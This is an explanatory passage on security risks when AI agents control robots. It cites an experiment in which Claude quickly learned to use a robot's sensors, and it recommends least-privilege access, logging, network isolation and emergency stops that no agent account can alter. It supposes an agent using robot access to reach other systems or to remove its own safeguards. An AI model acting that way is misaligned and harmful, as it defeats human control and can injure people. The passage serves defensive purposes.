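An outside agent could gain access to the robot, and an agent allowed to control the robot could use its connection to reach other systems. Ilie and colleagues' experiment suggests that unfamiliarity with a robot is no longer much of an obstacle. Although Claude had permission and a cable connection, it worked out how to use the robot's sensors in minutes, while people had needed hours.

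A breach of a robot's control system can injure people, and a company can't undo an injury the way it can often restore files from a backup after an ordinary computer breach. Many robots may also share one control system, so a single breach could affect all of them at once, while a surgeon's mistake usually harms one patient.

Following general security practice, an owner can give each agent access only to the machines it needs, keep records of its commands and separate robots from other systems. A robot's emergency stop and its limits on force and speed also need to work without the network, and no account the agent can use should be able to change them. Otherwise, an agent that gains control of the robot could also remove the protections meant to contain it.
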